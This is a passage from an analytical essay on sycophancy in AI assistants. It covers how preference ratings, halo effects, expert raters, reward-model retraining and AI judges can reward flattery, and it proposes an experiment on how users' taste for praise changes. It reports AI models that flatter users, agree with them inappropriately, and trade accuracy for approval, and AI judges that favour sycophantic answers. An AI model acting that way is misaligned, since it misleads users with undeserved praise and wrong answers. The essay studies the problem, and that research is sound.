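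Naveed and Fain repeatedly challenged their four personas on factual questions. By the end, the accuracy-first persona still gave the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. But people who discussed policy with the accuracy-first persona were the least satisfied, so a company that recorded only satisfaction would have ranked the most reliable persona last. They measured accuracy and satisfaction in different tasks, though, so we don't know how users would have rated the factual conversations.

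Suppose raters score a flattering response 3 for accuracy, 3 for usefulness and 5 for pleasantness, and a frank response 4, 4 and 3. Both total 11. If the company gives pleasantness half as much weight as the other two, the frank response wins by 9.5 to 8.5. But if the pleasant tone raises the flattering response's scores for accuracy and usefulness by half a point each, the two responses tie at 9.5.

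Such spillover, known as the halo effect, may be common. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 150 people rated language models on seven measures, and the average correlation between the ratings was 0.78. If ratings of accuracy and pleasantness were that closely linked, each would account for about 61% of the variation in the other. Responses that are good in one way may often be good in others, so the correlation doesn't prove that liking distorted people's judgment. But it means that seven questions can yield little more information than one. Kirk's trial is more encouraging, since engagingness and helpfulness showed different trends over the month.

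Users may also lack the knowledge to judge whether a response is accurate. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) tested advice for people whose abusers use technology against them, for example to track them. Participants rated how confident they would be in following each response and how difficult following it would be. Their ratings did not differ significantly between responses that experts had judged perfect and flawed. A company could therefore ask users whether a response was pleasant and useful to them, and ask someone qualified whether it was accurate.

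### Trained evaluators beside ordinary users

Trained evaluators could judge whether praise is deserved, while users judge whether they like it. A poetry editor, for example, can tell whether "wonderfully evocative" is an accurate description of a poem, which the poem's author often can't. OpenAI had this kind of expert judgment in April 2025, when some expert testers felt uneasy about GPT-4o, but the company gave more weight to users' approval.

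Experts don't represent users, however. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) recruited 28 trained writers to judge pairs of passages, and added ordinary readers because experts aren't always typical of book buyers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) also used both groups, with three trained readers and about 20 general readers judging each pair. Keeping the two groups' judgments separate avoids having to decide in advance whose taste should take priority.

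Expert raters are also expensive. The trained readers received $75 for judging the quality of ten pairs and $100 for judging their style. At the lower rate, three expert opinions on each of 1,000 pairs would cost $22,500. A company could save money by sending experts only the conversations where users asked for an opinion on their own work or conduct, since undeserved praise matters most there.

The preregistered study in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) offers a template for comparing the two kinds of evaluator. The researchers collected 30 posts from people seeking emotional help and generated three responses to each, from a default assistant, a friend and a therapist. Ordinary people rated the responses for helpfulness and desirability, and completed a simplified version of a nine-part checklist of response behaviours. Clinically trained evaluators and language models assessed many of the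 same responses. When a user approves of a response that a clinician criticises, this design can help show whether the user missed the problem or saw it and didn't mind.

For flattery, that distinction would matter because training might help raters who miss undeserved praise but would do little for those who recognise it and like it anyway.

### When every group rewards flattery

If newcomers choose flattery 60% of the time and habitual users 52%, reweighting the two groups cannot bring the overall share below 52%. A company that wants less flattery than that has to change something other than the raters.

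A company could give its reward model extra training on pairs in which the flattering response is marked as worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for sycophancy and four other biases, including length and vagueness. On average, the models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs, and the gap between how often models and people chose the biased response fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models did about as well as before on a general test. The company needs no information about its raters to use this method, but it has to decide for itself that the flattering response is worse.

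Shapira and colleagues see sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure of reward models, and take this as a reason to supervise models with explicit rules or other AI systems. But AI judges may choose flattering responses more often than people do. On Bharadwaj's planted pairs, three commercial models chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

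Rules can also reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views". The researchers then trained a small model on an AI judge's scores. The small model agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9% of test cases on average when the criteria favoured these values, and in 36.9% when they favoured the opposite values. The team deliberately chose values likely to cause this problem, so the result shows that it can happen but doesn't measure how often.

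Overriding a preference that every group shares also needs a justification. Delayed ratings could provide one if they showed that people regretted decisions they had based on praise. If people have no regrets and come to no harm, the case for removing compliments they enjoy is much weaker.

### A study to separate the effects of experience

If habitual users vote differently from newcomers, how a company should treat their votes depends partly on why. An experiment could distinguish four possible explanations: that users' response to flattery fades, that their expectations rise, that they get better at detecting flattery, and that people who dislike it leave.

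The researchers would recruit newcomers and habitual users, and randomly assign people in each group to a flattering or a plain assistant for four weeks. Both assistants would use the same model and give equally accurate advice, and neither would remember earlier conversations. Participants would use their assigned assistant in place of their usual one for low-risk tasks, such as poems and cover letters. The researchers would then switch half the people in each group to the other assistant and follow everyone for another four weeks.

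At the start and every two weeks, participants would choose between flattering and frank responses without knowing which assistant had produced them. They would also rate single responses, including some with deserved praise, and say which ones they considered flattering. The researchers would pay participants for these assessments but not for using the assistant, so anyone could stop using it, as ordinary users can, and still provide data.

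The table gives each hypothesis's predictions for people who start with the flattering assistant.

| Effect of experience | First four weeks | After a switch to the plain assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Fading response | Ratings of all praise fall, deserved or not, while ratings of frank responses hold steady; blind choices move towards frankness | Little displeasure; praise gradually regains its appeal |
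| Rising expectation | Ratings of both flattering and frank responses fall; blind choices stay the same or move towards flattery | Ratings of the assistant drop sharply, then recover |
| Better detection | People identify more flattery without more false alarms; undeserved praise loses appeal, but deserved praise does not | The skill remains, and blind choices change little |
| Departure | Each person's choices stay the same, but those who disliked flattery at the start are more likely to stop using the assistant | People who like flattery become more likely to stop |

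People who start with the plain assistant provide a comparison, because their response to praise should not fade without the flattery. If they switch to the flattering assistant after four weeks, the fading hypothesis predicts that they will enjoy its compliments at first and then tire of them. The expectation hypothesis also predicts that they will be especially pleased at first, but that their ratings of frank responses will then fall as well.

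Habitual users would bring expectations from their previous assistants, and the researchers could test for this early. If habitual users had got used to praise from those assistants, they should rate the plain assistant lower than newcomers do in the first week, and the gap should then narrow. The researchers could ask for past conversations to check how much praise each person had received.

Several effects could occur together. For example, if people rated frank responses lower over time but also got better at detecting flattery, both their expectations and their ability to detect flattery would probably have changed. The researchers would assess an additional group only at the end to check for panel conditioning, in which repeated assessment itself changes how people respond.

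The study would not need to be much larger than Kirk's. Suppose each participant makes 20 blind choices at the start and 20 after four weeks, and that the true change in preferences has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across people. Each person's measured change would then have a standard deviation of about 18 points, mostly because each person makes so few choices. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the flattering assistant's effect on newcomers and its effect on habitual users, the study would need about 430 people in each of the four groups, or 1,700 in total. If 89% completed the first phase, as in Kirk's trial, the researchers would need to recruit about 1,900. After the switch, each group would be half as large, and the smallest difference they could reliably detect between newcomers and habitual users would rise to about 7 points.

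Finding newcomers may be the hardest part, because almost everyone in the international panel that Kirk's team surveyed again in 2025 had already used an AI language model. A company could invite people as they open their first account, then ask whether they have used other assistants, since they may have spent years with a competitor's product.
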